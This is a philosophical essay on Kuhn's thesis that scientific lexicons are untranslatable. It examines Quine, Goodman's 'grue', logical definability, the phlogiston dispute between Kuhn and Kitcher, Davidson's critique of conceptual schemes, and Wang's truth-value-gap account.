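According to Kuhn, the speakers of B can understand a statement even if they can neither translate it nor borrow the word it depends on. In 1983 he distinguished translation from interpretation, as Sankey explains in an article on Kuhn and Quine. A translator already knows both languages, while an interpreter starts with a language he doesn't know and works out what its speakers mean. He may succeed completely and then find that his own language has no equivalent for what he has learned. Kuhn held that historians can and must interpret an old theory, but that they can't translate it. Melogno (2020) presents the distinction as Kuhn's way of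 answering Donald Davidson and Hilary Putnam, who had objected that Kuhn himself used modern English to explain the ideas he called incommensurable with ours.

Kindi recalls that Kuhn, in the postscript to his 1962 book, advised scientists who were talking past each other to treat one another as members of different language communities and become translators. He accepted at the time that their translations might be very long and complicated. Later he defined incommensurability as untranslatability, and even said that "untranslatable" was the better word. The change was partly in what he counted as a translation, since he had earlier accepted long and clumsy paraphrases.

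Kuhn thought that W. V. O. Quine had confused the two activities in *Word and Object* (1960). Quine imagined a linguist, whom he called a radical translator, who arrives among people whose language no outsider knows and hears them say "gavagai" when a rabbit runs by. The linguist might translate this as "rabbit", but the speakers' behaviour fits "undetached rabbit part" just as well, provided he adjusts his translations of other words to match. Quine concluded that many translation manuals could fit everything the speakers do and yet contradict one another.

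Kuhn replied that Quine's linguist is learning a language rather than translating it. If the linguist succeeds, he will be bilingual and able to use "gavagai" as the local people do, but English may still have no word or phrase that can replace it. For example, the local people might use "gavagai" for rabbits and some other small animals but not for rabbits kept in hutches. The linguist may then know exactly when to say it and still have no English kind term for it.

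Kuhn claimed that most of Quine's arguments support the opposite conclusion equally well, that there are often no acceptable translations rather than endlessly many. He thought those arguments force us to give up either the traditional notion of meaning or the assumption that whatever people can express in one language they can express in any other. Quine gave up the first, and Kuhn gave up the second.

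Kuhn's complaint about Quine seems fair, but it shows only that we can't infer that a language is translatable from somebody having learned it. Kuhn admitted that learnability might still imply translatability, and asked only that philosophers argue for this instead of assuming it. By the same standard, he needed to argue that the translation doesn't exist, and for cross-cutting kinds his argument is the one set out above.

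### The bilingual

A person who has learned both taxonomies understands everything that either community says. But Kuhn thought that such a bilingual must always remember which community he is talking to. For example, "the earth is not a planet" is true when a historian says it in the language of Ptolemaic astronomers, but false when he says it to a Copernican. Kuhn added that strong evidence for a statement in one lexicon need not be evidence for the identically worded statement in the other. A bilingual who loses track may therefore also offer people reasons that have no bearing on what they believe.

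In her *Editor's Introduction*, Mladenović mentions that this drawback comes with an advantage. Most people experience the categories of their first language as natural and inevitable, but bilinguals find it easier to realise that the world doesn't force any one set of kinds on us.

In *Dubbing and Redubbing* Kuhn allowed that the bilingual can merge his two lexicons into one, and said that historians do this for themselves and their readers. But he called it a peculiar sort of enrichment, because speakers have to keep the added terms separate and use them only for special purposes. He compared it to adding the word "grue", which the philosopher Nelson Goodman invented for a puzzle about induction. A thing is grue if it is examined before a certain future date and is green, or if it is not examined before that date and is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. Yet we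 expect emeralds first examined after that date to be green, so we project "green", not "grue", onto unexamined cases. Kuhn thought that a modern historian treats the old chemical terms in the same way, and can explain and quote them but doesn't use them to predict what will happen in a laboratory.

Kuhn therefore thought that speakers of B can take in the foreign word, but only as a word they mention or use on behalf of other people. On his view, they can't use it alongside their own kind terms to describe the world and form expectations about it.

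### What the conclusion claims

Kuhn's conclusion concerns particular statements and a particular pair of lexicons. If a statement in A depends on a kind that cuts across the kinds of B, no sentence of B can express it unless B's taxonomy changes. Kuhn wrote that speakers of B "cannot in principle" articulate such a statement. The same holds for statements in B that depend on kinds that cut across those of A. No third language could therefore express everything in both, since its taxonomy would have to contain the overlapping kinds. Kuhn accepted this and denied that any lingua franca could express the whole content of even two scientific specialties.

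Kuhn didn't claim that the two communities cannot understand each other, or that most statements are affected. In the many areas where their lexicons agree, both communities make assertions and use evidence in the same way. Some kind terms are also easy to translate. His example is "gold", which has nearly the same place in every lexicon and has referred to almost the same samples throughout history.

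McDowell (2025) agrees with Kuhn that the thesis had always been local. Whether or not that is true of his position in 1962, the later thesis is still stronger than some of its defenders want. Sankey defends untranslatability only between the special vocabularies of two theories. On his reading, the words of one theory have no equivalents among the words of the other, but a historian can discuss both in ordinary English, which contains much more than either. This is easier to defend than Kuhn's claim that no language could express both. If English can take in both vocabularies and state what each community believed, then people can make both sets of statements in English.

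### From "cannot be added" to "cannot be said"

The weak step in the argument is the last one. Premises 2 and 3 imply at most that speakers of B don't have a certain kind term and can't adopt it as one of their own. The conclusion that they can't make the statement follows only if the statement needs a kind term. Sankey points out that translation need not be word for word, so speakers of B might be able to make the same statement with a phrase.

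Kuhn's own comparison with "grue" shows that the argument is missing something. "Grue" and "green" partly overlap. An emerald in a museum today is both. Among stones that nobody examines before the date, a green emerald is only green and a blue sapphire is only grue. English has no ordinary kind term that applies to exactly the grue things. Nor can English speakers start using "grue" as a working kind term alongside "green", because they would then expect newly mined emeralds to be both green and blue. Premises 2 and 3 are therefore true of "grue", so the argument implies that English speakers can't say that emeralds are grue, but they can say it by using the definition.

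Kuhn noticed part of this, admitting in a footnote that the two colour vocabularies can be translated into each other and that his comparison is therefore incomplete. He explains that "grue" and its partner "bleen" leave the structure of the colour vocabulary unchanged. That may be a real difference from the planets, but it isn't part of the numbered argument. Kuhn could instead insist that a translator must replace every kind term with another kind term. Then "grue" would be untranslatable, contrary to his footnote, and the conclusion would mean little more than that B has no single word for the thing.

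A defender of Kuhn might answer that a phrase can cover the right objects and still lose what was important in the statement. A Ptolemaic astronomer who says that Mercury, Venus, the earth, Mars, Jupiter and Saturn travel around the sun has named every Copernican planet then known. When William Herschel discovered Uranus in 1781, anyone who believed that planets travel around the sun had a reason to expect Uranus to do so once they counted it as a planet. Someone who believed only the sentence with six names had no such reason. The list therefore does not translate the Copernican statement, even though both sentences covered the same known planets before 1781.

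This is a good objection to lists, but it doesn't apply to some other phrases. Kuhn conceded that modern chemists can use the phrase "liquid H2O" to pick out what people called "water" in 1750. Apart from marginal differences, the phrase applies to the same samples, including those nobody has examined yet. A modern chemist can therefore translate "there is water in the glass" with a sentence that is true in exactly the same situations, which is the test Kuhn applied to the cat on the mat. *Incommensurability and Translation. Revisiting Kuhn* (2013) also concludes that local incommensurability is compatible with translation, though it relies on David Pearce's work on reducing one theory to another.

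The phrase "liquid H2O" leaves out the old belief that water becomes a different substance when it freezes. A modern chemist can apparently state that belief too, and add that it is false, unless "substance" has also changed its meaning. To defend his conclusion, Kuhn would have to show that modern chemists also have no phrase for the old sense of "substance", and none for the other words they would need to explain it.

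## Whether one theory's kinds can be defined in the other's vocabulary

A Ptolemaic astronomer who has no word for the Copernican planets might still have a phrase for them. In *Commensurability, Comparability, Communicability* Kuhn denied that one theory's vocabulary can define all the terms of another, and Sankey thinks untranslatability requires at least that some terms can't be defined this way. Logicians have an exact notion of definability, which sometimes lets us prove that no phrase in one theory's vocabulary defines a given term of the other.

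A kind is definable in a vocabulary if some formula of that vocabulary picks out exactly the kind's members. The formula may be as long as we like, and it may combine the vocabulary's own words with logical ones such as "not", "and", "or", "some" and "is the same thing as". Lecture notes from UCLA give an example from arithmetic. Suppose our vocabulary for the whole numbers, positive and negative, has only addition and multiplication, with no word for "negative" and no sign for "less than". We can still define the numbers that aren't negative as the sums of four squares, because Lagrange proved that every whole number from zero upwards is such a sum, and no negative number is.

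Nobody would find this definition by looking through the vocabulary for a similar word. To show that a kind is undefinable, we need a method that rules out every formula that could define it at once.

### The swapping test

An automorphism is a rearrangement of the objects under discussion in which each object takes exactly one place, possibly its own, and every place has one occupant. Each object must also fall under the same words of the vocabulary as the object it replaces. Soimort wiki's *Definability and Homomorphisms* gives a theorem that an automorphism h preserves everything definable, so a formula is true of an object a exactly when it is true of h(a).

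For a vocabulary of kind terms, the proof starts with the shortest formulas and builds up:

1. "x is a star" is true of a exactly when it is true of h(a), because h exchanges stars only with stars.
2. "x is the same thing as y" gives no trouble, because h never sends two objects to the same place.
3. If two formulas pass the test, so do the formulas we make from them with "not", "and" and "or".
4. Suppose "there is some y related to x in such-and-such a way" is true of a because of some object b. Then it is true of h(a) because of h(b). The same reasoning works backwards, since every object is h of something.

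So if a rearrangement preserves the vocabulary but exchanges a member of some kind with a non-member, no formula defines that kind.

The Italian mathematician Alessandro Padoa described the idea behind this test in 1900. His version compares two interpretations of a theory that differ on only one word. If the theory is true on both, its other words don't define that one. Evert Beth proved the converse in 1953 for theories in first-order logic, the standard logic of "every" and "some" applied to objects. If the other words in such a theory don't define a word, two interpretations like these exist.

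If a Copernican has only the predicates "planet", "star" and "satellite", no formula in them, however long, can pick out Ptolemy's planets among the bodies that astronomers knew before the telescope. Exchanging the sun with Sirius, and leaving everything else where it is, doesn't change the members of any Copernican kind, because both are Copernican stars. But it does change which bodies are Ptolemaic planets, because the sun is one and Sirius isn't. Exchanging the earth with Mars gives a second proof, because both are Copernican planets and only Mars is a Ptolemaic one.

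Using only the terms "planet", "star" and "satellite", a Copernican can define just eight collections of bodies, because he can include or leave out each group but can't divide it. The collection closest to Ptolemy's planets is "planet or satellite". It includes all seven of Ptolemy's planets except the sun, but it also includes the earth, which Ptolemy didn't count as a planet.

The test also works in the other direction. If the Ptolemaic astronomer has only the words "planet" and "star", exchanging the sun with Mars leaves his kinds unchanged, because he counts both as planets. But Mars is a Copernican planet and the sun isn't. With these two words, he can pick out the earth as the one body that is neither a planet nor a star, but he can't separate the sun and moon from the other five planets.

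### Overlap without undefinability

A kind can be defined in another theory's vocabulary even if it only partially overlaps one of that theory's kinds. Suppose some sailors use "fish" for cod, herring and whales alike. Their kind partially overlaps the zoologist's "mammal", since whales belong to both kinds, dogs only to the zoologist's, and cod only to the sailors'. The zoologist can still define the sailors' word as "fish or whale".

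A theory can also lack the vocabulary to define another theory's kind when their kinds don't partially overlap. Every spaniel is a dog, but someone whose only word for animals is "dog" can't define "spaniel", because "dog" doesn't distinguish spaniels from terriers.

If a lexicon contains only a finite stock of kind terms, a kind is undefinable in it exactly when some objects that fall under all the same terms belong to the kind and others don't. Ptolemy's "planet" divides the Copernican stars, since it includes the sun but not Sirius. The sailors' "fish" divides the mammals, but only where the zoologist already has a word for the division. Cross-cutting kinds therefore establish Kuhn's claim about definition only if no other word in the lexicon marks the division. For the planets, this means that a Copernican must have no description that is true of the sun but not of Sirius.

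### The rest of the astronomer's vocabulary

Copernicans can tell the sun from Sirius, for example by using the sun's name. "The sun, or any planet or satellite except the earth" picks out exactly Ptolemy's seven planets among the bodies known before the telescope. But this definition works by naming the exceptions, so we have little reason to trust it for bodies that astronomers had not yet discovered.

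A better definition comes from the observations that both astronomers were trying to explain. We can add the phrase "appears from the earth to move against the fixed stars" to the Copernican vocabulary. The sun passes through the constellations of the zodiac in a year, and the moon does so in about a month. Mercury, Venus, Mars, Jupiter and Saturn also change their positions among the stars. Sirius does not appear to do so to the naked eye, and the earth doesn't appear in its own sky. The phrase therefore applies to Ptolemy's seven planets and to none of the other bodies in the example. Exchanging the sun with Sirius now changes which bodies the phrase applies to, so the proof of undefinability fails.

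The definition isn't quite right. Comets also move against the stars, but followers of Aristotle did not count them as planets because they thought comets were something burning in the air below the moon. A Copernican can exclude most comets by adding that the body must be permanently present and keep to the zodiac. The "fixed" stars need a qualification too, since Edmond Halley reported in 1718 that Sirius and some other bright stars had shifted since antiquity. Telescopes revealed harder cases, such as the moons of Jupiter, which satisfy the definition, though it isn't clear whether Ptolemy's usage settles that they are planets.

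Kuhn would have expected the trouble with comets. Kuukkanen (2006), in *Meaning Change in the Context of Thomas S. Kuhn's Philosophy*, reports that Kuhn argued that a single property normally can't determine what a kind term applies to, because speakers need several features to tell a kind from its alternatives. Kuhn also held that most kinds have no defining list of features. Kuukkanen replies that past failures to find one don't show that nobody ever will. In any case, a definition in the logician's sense has to match the kind's members, but it need not describe how anyone learns to recognise them. If the kind has vague boundaries, no sharp formula will match it exactly, but that is equally true in the language the kind comes from.

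The Ptolemaic astronomer can improve his vocabulary in the same way. He can define a Copernican planet as "the earth, or any body other than the sun and the moon that appears to move against the fixed stars", and then state, and reject, the claim that all these bodies travel around the sun. Unlike a list of six names, this definition also covers Uranus, which moves against the stars, though comets are again an exception. It is also better than defining a Copernican planet as a body that travels around the sun and around nothing else. He has the words for that definition too, although he thinks that no such bodies exist, but it would make "planets travel around the sun" trivially true, and Copernicus meant it as a substantive claim.

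This comes close to a direct counterexample to Kuhn's conclusion that the Copernican statement about the planets can't be expressed in the Ptolemaic taxonomy. Kuhn is right if the Ptolemaic astronomer can use only kind terms, as swapping the sun with Mars proves. But the astronomer's language also contains names, relations and words for what he sees in the sky, and whether he can define the Copernican kind depends on his whole language.

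### What a definition preserves

A definition that picks out the right bodies may still fail as a translation, because it isn't enough for two expressions to apply to the same things. "Phlogiston" and "unicorn" both apply to nothing, and no one would translate one as the other. The same problem arises for some expressions that do apply to things. In a stock philosophical example, the creatures with hearts are the same as the creatures with kidneys, yet a report about hearts isn't a report about kidneys. Sankey argues in *Translation Failure Between Theories* that one set of objects can belong to more than one kind, so a translator also has to preserve what sort of kind the set forms.

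We might also require a translation to preserve inferences. A Ptolemaic astronomer who learns that a newly found body is a planet infers that it travels around the earth, but a Copernican who learns only that the body moves against the stars does not. Brigandt (2005), in *An Alternative to Kitcher's Theory of Conceptual Progress*, identifies the content of a scientific concept with the inferences and explanations it supports. By that standard, the Copernican's definition changes the content. McDowell describes a common reading of Kuhn that is at least as strict, on which a theoretical term's meaning consists entirely of its definition and its connections to other theoretical terms.

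It is difficult to decide which inferences are part of a word's meaning. Ancient astronomers disagreed about whether Mercury and Venus lie nearer to us than the sun, so they drew different conclusions from "Venus is a planet". If every inference is part of the meaning, they were not speaking the same language. Hatef finds one argument for untranslatability in Kuhn's contextual view of meaning and another in his account of kind terms, but concedes that accepting the resulting conditions would severely limit translation. If only some inferences are part of the meaning, we need a way to separate them from ordinary beliefs, and philosophers have not agreed on one. A Copernican can still give his definition and then add that Ptolemy's followers believed all these bodies to travel around the earth. A reader of both sentences knows which inference the Ptolemaic astronomer would draw, but as a belief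 rather than as part of the word's meaning.

The remaining question is whether the defined kind stays projectible. Goodman's "grue" illustrates the problem. A thing is grue if someone examines it before a chosen date and it is green, or if no one does and it is blue. "Bleen" has the same definition with the colors swapped. English speakers can therefore define both words exactly, but a person who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" can also define "green": a thing is green if someone examines it before the date and it is grue, or if no one does and it is bleen. To this person, "green" seems odd because its application depends on a date.

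The two vocabularies can therefore pick out the same collections of things, past and future. But if each group of speakers projects its familiar words, the two groups will expect different colours when they dig up an emerald after the date. We can't tell by logic who is right. Goodman favoured "green" because it is better entrenched, meaning people have used it in far more past predictions. Whether or not he was right, a definition can pick out all and only a kind's members without giving anyone a reason to project the kind.

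The planets are a milder case. The phrase "body that moves against the stars" supports some of a Copernican's expectations, such as where to look at night, but fewer than his own "planet" does. Five of Ptolemy's planets sometimes reverse direction among the stars, while the sun and moon never do. The Copernican explains these reversals by the motions of the earth and the other planets around the sun, and he would expect them of Uranus because it is a planet in his sense.

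Kuhn was therefore right that a community may be able to define a foreign kind without adopting it for its own predictions. But an English speaker can accurately report, in English, that grue-speakers expect emeralds to look blue after the date, without sharing that expectation. Projectibility matters much more to which kinds a community will rely on than to what its members can state.

### Priestley's new gas

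Kuhn and Philip Kitcher argued about translation using a messier example from chemistry. According to the phlogiston theory, a burning body gives off phlogiston, and the surrounding air can absorb only a limited amount of it, so a flame in a closed jar goes out. The theory also says that metals contain phlogiston, and that a metal heated in air loses it and leaves a powder called a calx, which modern chemists call an oxide.

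Sankey describes how Joseph Priestley heated the red calx of mercury with a burning lens and obtained mercury and an unfamiliar gas. The gas was good to breathe, and things burned in it better than in common air. Priestley reasoned that the calx had taken up phlogiston to become a metal again, so the gas was air that had lost its phlogiston. On his account, things burned so well in it because it had plenty of room for the phlogiston they gave off. He called it "dephlogisticated air". Lavoisier later called the same gas "oxygen".

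It is hard to say what Priestley's phrase "dephlogisticated air" referred to. If it means air from which phlogiston has been removed, it refers to nothing, because phlogiston does not exist. But Priestley collected the gas and breathed it, and he was surely talking about something when he described the experience.

Kitcher proposed in 1978 that we assign a referent to each use of "dephlogisticated air" separately. When Priestley reported the effects of breathing the gas, the phrase referred to oxygen, because samples of oxygen had prompted the report. When he meant whatever remains after removing phlogiston from air, it referred to nothing. Brigandt explains that Kitcher later made the referent depend on the speaker's dominant intention, which might be to refer to a sample in front of him or to whatever fits a description. Kitcher called the set of all the ways speakers fix a term's reference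 its "reference potential", and he identified scientific concepts with reference potentials.

On this account, phlogiston chemists used the phrase in both ways because they accepted the hypothesis that the gas from the red calx is the gas left when phlogiston leaves the air. Lavoisier rejected the hypothesis but knew that Priestley accepted it, so he could usually work out what Priestley was talking about. Kitcher accepted that modern chemistry has no single equivalent for the old phrase. In a 1983 passage quoted by Sankey, he said that the later language will contain no term "used in the same variety of ways as the old expressions". Kuhn agreed, but he and Kitcher disagreed about how much this matters.

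### Kuhn's reply

Kuhn answered in 1983 that translating a term's uses one at a time loses what made the text coherent. A phlogiston chemist uses one phrase throughout because he thinks he is discussing one substance. A modern translation that has "oxygen" in one sentence and a different expression in the next hides that belief. Where a use refers to nothing, the translator may have no modern word for it, and Sankey notes that Kuhn spoke of a "blank" at such points.

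We can test Kuhn's objection on Priestley's own reasoning, set out as an argument:

1. Dephlogisticated air can absorb more phlogiston than common air can.
2. The gas from the red calx is dephlogisticated air.
3. The gas from the red calx can therefore absorb more phlogiston than common air can.

This argument is valid, though its premises rest on a false theory. In line 1 the phrase means air without phlogiston. If a translator writes "oxygen" in line 2, because Priestley had a sample of it in front of him, the premises no longer share a term, the conclusion doesn't follow, and Priestley appears to have made an elementary mistake. If the translator writes "air without phlogiston" in both lines, the argument is valid again, but only because he has stopped translating the uses separately, so Kuhn's complaint is correct here.

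Kitcher might have replied that the phrase was ambiguous, as "bank" is. A French translator can write "rive" for the side of a river and "banque" for the place that keeps money without destroying any unity in the English word. Sankey answers this well by pointing out that the two meanings of "bank" are unrelated, whereas Priestley intended all his uses of "dephlogisticated air" to apply to a single substance. They referred to different things because he was wrong about the gas, and a speaker can make that sort of mistake without using an ambiguous word.

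It is also unclear how to sort the uses. Brigandt cites Stathis Psillos's objection that none of Priestley's intentions was dominant. Priestley intended to refer both to the gas in his vessel and to air without phlogiston, and since he thought these were the same, he never had to choose. He would have made the same assertions whichever intention we attribute to him. This is a serious problem for any rule meant to cover every use, though some uses are still clear, such as Priestley's description of how the gas felt in his lungs, which refers to the gas.

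Brigandt raises the further difficulty that two chemists can refer to the same gas without knowing that they do, in which case they can't yet formulate their disagreement. Kitcher's theory of reference doesn't by itself imply that they will find out. In this episode they did, because Lavoisier, as Sankey reports, learned from Priestley how to produce the gas. Anyone who could follow the procedure could identify the substance without accepting Priestley's name for it.

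A translator could preserve Priestley's reasoning by using one definition everywhere, such as "air without the substance that escapes in burning". The argument above is then valid, and the reader can see why Priestley found it convincing. But the report about breathing then describes breathing a gas that doesn't exist. Translating each use separately preserves what Priestley got right about oxygen but loses his reasoning. No single modern expression can preserve both, because it would have to join two things that modern chemists think are separate.

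Kuhn can fairly call this a failure of exact translation, but it doesn't follow that modern English can't express what Priestley said. A historian can use the uniform definition and add a note that the gas in the vessel was oxygen. Kuhn would count the note as interpretation, but it is in English, and a reader with both the translation and the note has all of Priestley's claims about the gas.

### Defining the disputed words together

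Kuhn could object that the uniform definition uses modern words, and that the older chemists explained phlogiston as a "principle", one of the words he thought a reader has to learn together with "phlogiston". But Sankey explains the old sense of "principle" in one sentence of ordinary English, as a basic constituent of a body whose presence gives the body certain properties, such as being able to burn.

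Sankey still concludes that the oxygen theory can't translate "phlogiston". He considers defining it as whatever a burning body gives off, but points out that this is too loose, because Lavoisier also thought that burning releases something. Lavoisier called it caloric, the matter of heat, and held that it comes out of the oxygen gas. Phlogiston was supposed to be in the body before it burned, and burning was supposed to be its escape. According to Sankey, a chemist can't use this description to fix a term's reference within the oxygen theory, because nothing fits the description according to that theory.

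This seems to confuse refusing to believe a description with being unable to formulate it. Lavoisier had to be able to formulate the claim that burning releases something the body already contained in order to deny it. People can define "unicorn" without believing in unicorns. Sankey, in *Incommensurability and Theory Change*, comes close to accepting this when he allows that two theories can be compared through the term "phlogiston" even if it refers to nothing, provided it would refer to the same thing in both if it referred at all.

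Sankey also has a stricter test, on which a term is translatable only if some expression of the other theory has its reference fixed in all the same ways. "Dephlogisticated air" fails because oxygen chemists deny that the sample fits the description. But this test is stricter than Kuhn's own account of a lexicon, on which one birdwatcher can recognise ducks by the neck and another by the call. If every way of fixing reference had to match, the two birdwatchers' uses of "duck" would not count as translations of each other.

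The philosopher David Lewis's *How to Define Theoretical Terms* (1970) gives a general technique for defining words that people can only learn as a group. Both *Commensurability, Comparability, Communicability* and Kitcher's response list it in their bibliographies. We can write the phlogiston theory as one long sentence, replacing "phlogiston", "principle" and the other disputed words with the letters x, y and so on, and keeping the words that both sides share, such as "metal", "burn" and "heavier". We then define phlogiston as the x that, together with some y and the rest, makes the whole sentence true. If nothing does, "phlogiston" refers to nothing, which is what Lavoisier believed. The definition isn't circular, because it contains none of the disputed words, and it keeps the connections between them.

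One problem with this technique is that phlogiston chemists disagreed among themselves, and some came to identify phlogiston with the gas we call hydrogen, so whoever writes the definition has to decide which of their claims belong in the sentence. Lewis also needed the letters to have only one solution, since otherwise the definition doesn't settle which thing is phlogiston. Finally, the technique works only if the two theories share enough words, and in this case they shared quite a few. Chemists on both sides could use a balance, and *The Hidden History of Phlogiston* recounts how Kitcher and others, following Lavoisier, argued against the theory from the weights of substances before and after burning.

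Kuhn said that most terms keep their meanings from one theory to the other and only a small group causes trouble, which is the strongest reason to expect enough shared words to define the rest. To show that the small group still can't be defined, he would need two interpretations of the phlogiston theory that match on every shared word but differ on what phlogiston is. He argued instead that students have to learn the words together, which doesn't show that two such interpretations exist.

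## Untranslatable schemes and sentences without truth values

Kuhn's argument assumes that we can recognise a statement as meaningful and still be unable to translate it. The American philosopher Donald Davidson attacked a more general version of this assumption in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974). A conceptual scheme is a system of categories through which a person or a culture understands the world. Kuhn and others seemed to hold that two schemes can differ so much that beliefs in one have no counterparts in the other. Davidson thought nobody had explained what this could mean.

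Davidson tied schemes to languages. If people can translate between two languages, the speakers of both may share a scheme, so a different scheme would require an untranslatable language. Translation fails completely if no significant range of sentences in one language can be translated into the other, and partially if some sentences can be translated and others can't. Davidson argued that we can't make sense of complete failure, and that partial failure doesn't show that people have different schemes.

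### Complete failure

Suppose explorers meet creatures who make elaborate noises at one another, and no linguist ever translates the noises. It isn't obvious why we should call them a language. A quick argument is that any evidence that we can't interpret an activity in our language is also evidence that the activity isn't speech. Davidson thought this was true but needed support, because as it stands it comes close to making translatability part of the definition of a language.

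He found some support in the connection between speech and belief. A person who asserts something intentionally represents herself as believing it. To treat the creatures' noises as assertions, we would have to credit the creatures with detailed beliefs and intentions, which it seems unlikely we could do without translating their words. Davidson admitted that the case remains obscure until we know more about how translating people's words relates to describing their beliefs.

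Someone might answer that untranslatability could build up in stages. Perhaps we can translate Saturnian and Saturnians can translate Plutonian, but we can't translate Plutonian. Davidson replied that our only evidence that the Saturnians were translating anything would be our own translation of what they told us, which we might begin to doubt. This reply isn't very strong, because if our translations of Saturnian had worked for years on every other subject, one surprising claim would hardly discredit them.

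Davidson next considered whether we could recognise a language by its relation to the world or to experience. Defenders of schemes say that a scheme organises or fits one of these. But we can only organise something that has parts. We can organise the shoes and shirts in a closet, but we wouldn't know what to do if someone asked us to organise the closet but not the things in it. A language that organises familiar things or events has to pick them out roughly as ours does, so it would be much like our own.

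The idea of fitting also fails, in his view, because a theory that fits all possible evidence is just a true theory. An alternative scheme would then be "largely true but not translatable". Davidson argued that we don't understand truth apart from translation, and he relied on a test that the logician Alfred Tarski proposed for theories of truth. Such a theory must give, for every sentence of a language, the conditions under which it is true. In English, for example, we say that "Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if snow is white, and the second half of this statement translates the German sentence.

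Tarski's test requires a translation into the language in which we state the theory, which needn't be our native language. Someone who had learned Plutonian could state the truth conditions of Plutonian sentences in Plutonian. The test therefore doesn't show that every language can be translated into English. Kuhn's later thesis doesn't depend on this point, though, because it concerns only local failures of translation.

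### Partial failure

Davidson conceded to Kuhn that one language may have words whose extensions no word of another language matches. We can understand such a local failure of translation because the successful translations around it make clear what has failed. This is close to Kuhn's mature view of "planet". Ptolemaic and Copernican astronomers can both identify Mars and the sun, and then compare which of them each side calls a planet.

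Davidson rejected the further claim that such a failure shows a difference in concepts rather than in beliefs. Suppose a ketch sails past and your companion says, "Look at that handsome yawl." Ketches and yawls both have two masts and differ in where the smaller one stands. If your companion has good eyesight and a clear view, he probably saw the mast's position correctly but uses "yawl" differently from you.

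Davidson held that we interpret foreign languages by the same method. We start from the sentences that speakers accept and assume that most of them are true, which philosophers call the principle of charity. We then adjust our account of what the words mean and what the speakers believe until both are reasonable. Davidson thought we have no alternative to charity, because we can't work out what people mean without knowing much of what they believe, or what they believe without knowing much of what they mean. He concluded that if some difference remains, no general principle or evidence can force us to attribute it to their concepts rather than their beliefs.

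We can apply this method to Ptolemy's followers, who accepted "the sun is a planet" and rejected "the earth is a planet". If they used "planet" as Copernicans do, they were wrong both times. If they used it for bodies that appear to move against the fixed stars, they were right both times, and their mistake was to believe that all these bodies travel around the earth. The second interpretation is clearly better, for the same reason as with the yawl. Evidence can therefore favour the view that two groups use a word differently, and Davidson's argument is compatible with Kuhn's claim that "planet" changed its extension.

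However, we reached the better interpretation by finding an English phrase for the Ptolemaic word. Kuhn needs a case in which we can tell that a foreign word differs from all of ours but have no phrase for it. Davidson's concession allows for such cases without giving an example.

### Describing what English supposedly cannot express

Davidson also remarked that Kuhn is brilliant at describing pre-revolutionary science in "our post-revolutionary idiom". Hilary Putnam made a related criticism in *Reason, Truth and History* (1981). Sankey, in *Incommensurability*, explains the objection the two philosophers share. If modern readers can understand an old scientific term, that suggests they can translate it. A historian who explains in English a term she calls untranslatable has therefore apparently translated it.

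Kuhn answered in 1983 that such a historian is interpreting, not translating. When she describes the phlogiston theory, she teaches her readers to use its terms. This is a good answer to the charge of incoherence, because a textbook written mostly in English can teach Russian words that have no exact English equivalent.

It doesn't show that translation fails, however. The way the historian teaches the term matters. If she gives a description that applies to exactly the right things, her readers can use it in place of the word. Readers given only examples, which is how Kuhn thought we learn most kind terms, may learn to classify new cases without having a description to substitute. But for the Ptolemaic "planet" she can give a description that is at least approximately right.

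Kuhn's reply therefore deals with complete failure of translation better than with partial failure. Someone who has learned a foreign language can confirm that it is a language, even if she can't translate it. To show a partial failure, we also need to know what counts as English. Once an English reader has learned the old use of "planet", she can say "most Ptolemaic planets do not travel around the earth". Kuhn would say that she is now using two lexicons, while a follower of Davidson could say that her own language has grown to include the Ptolemaic term.

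*The Relativistic Legacy of Kuhn and Feyerabend* points out that local failures of translation also avoid Davidson's problem about evidence. If only a small group of technical terms within a natural language can't be translated, the people who use them are clearly still speaking a language.

In his 1990 address, Kuhn took up Davidson's title. He suggested that a lexical taxonomy might be better described as a conceptual scheme, provided that "the 'very notion' of a conceptual scheme" is that of a way in which some part of the mind operates, rather than a set of beliefs. People and even animals would need this way of operating before they could have beliefs, and it would limit the beliefs they could conceive. This would separate concepts from beliefs, which Davidson denied was possible. But it is a psychological hypothesis, and Kuhn left the reasons for it to his unfinished book. The limit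 also can't be firm, because a historian who learns Aristotle's terms comes to conceive of Aristotle's beliefs.

### Candidates for truth or falsity

The same address contains another proposal, which doesn't mention translation. Hacking had argued in 1982 that new styles of reasoning introduce new candidates for truth or falsity into science. Kuhn took this up and divided the evaluation of a scientific statement into two steps:

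1. Ask whether the statement is a candidate for truth or falsity. The answer depends on the lexicon.
2. If it is, ask whether it is rational to assert it. Given a lexicon, something like the normal rules of evidence decides this.

On this account, to accept a statement as a candidate for truth or falsity is to accept it into a game whose rules forbid asserting both a statement and its contrary. Poets and mystics often play other games. Kuhn held that Ptolemaic astronomers put forward such candidates, but that a modern historian who repeats their claims to a modern audience does not.

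Kuhn seems to confuse a speaker's not asserting a sentence with the sentence's having no truth value. An actor who says "it is snowing in Moscow" on stage isn't asserting it, but the sentence is still true or false. Similarly, a historian may say "the sun travels around the earth" only to explain what Ptolemy thought, and that sentence is false whether or not she asserts it. Kuhn would need a different argument to show that a sentence has no truth value.

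Kuhn claims that a statement may be a candidate for truth or falsity in one lexicon and not in another. This is more interesting than the point that the same words may make different statements in two lexicons, which isn't enough to establish his claim. Davidson had already called it a "pedestrian and familiar fact" that a sentence's truth depends on the language it belongs to.

### Wang's reconstruction

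Wang (2002), in *Taxonomy, truth-value gaps and incommensurability*, builds a whole account of incommensurability on that claim. According to Wang, Kuhn's real subject was always the breakdown of communication between scientific communities. Most readers take Kuhn to explain these breakdowns through translation, and Wang sets out their interpretation in four steps:

1. Speakers of two competing scientific languages can communicate effectively only if translation between the languages is possible.
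2. Translation is possible only if there is a systematic way to match the kind terms of the two languages by what they refer to.
3. There is such a way only if the two languages share a taxonomic structure.
4. Effective communication therefore requires a shared taxonomic structure.

Wang rejects this reading for two reasons, summarised from an earlier paper of his. The first is that translation is neither necessary nor sufficient for communication, and the second is that there is no satisfactory notion of untranslatability that could explain incommensurability. The claim that translation isn't necessary defeats step 1, since two historians who have both learned Ptolemaic astronomy can discuss it in its own terms without translating anything. But it doesn't affect Kuhn's argument that speakers of one lexicon can't make some of the statements that speakers of another can, because that argument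 isn't about communication. Wang's second reason would affect Kuhn's argument, but Wang gives little support for that reason here.

Wang explains incommensurability through truth-value gaps instead of translation. A truth-value gap is a sentence that is neither true nor false when judged within a given language. Wang counts two scientific languages as incommensurable when core sentences of one have truth values in that language but lack them in the other because the two taxonomies don't match. Core sentences are those that presuppose the lexicon of their language. His examples include "Element a contains more phlogiston than element b" and "Planets revolve about the earth".

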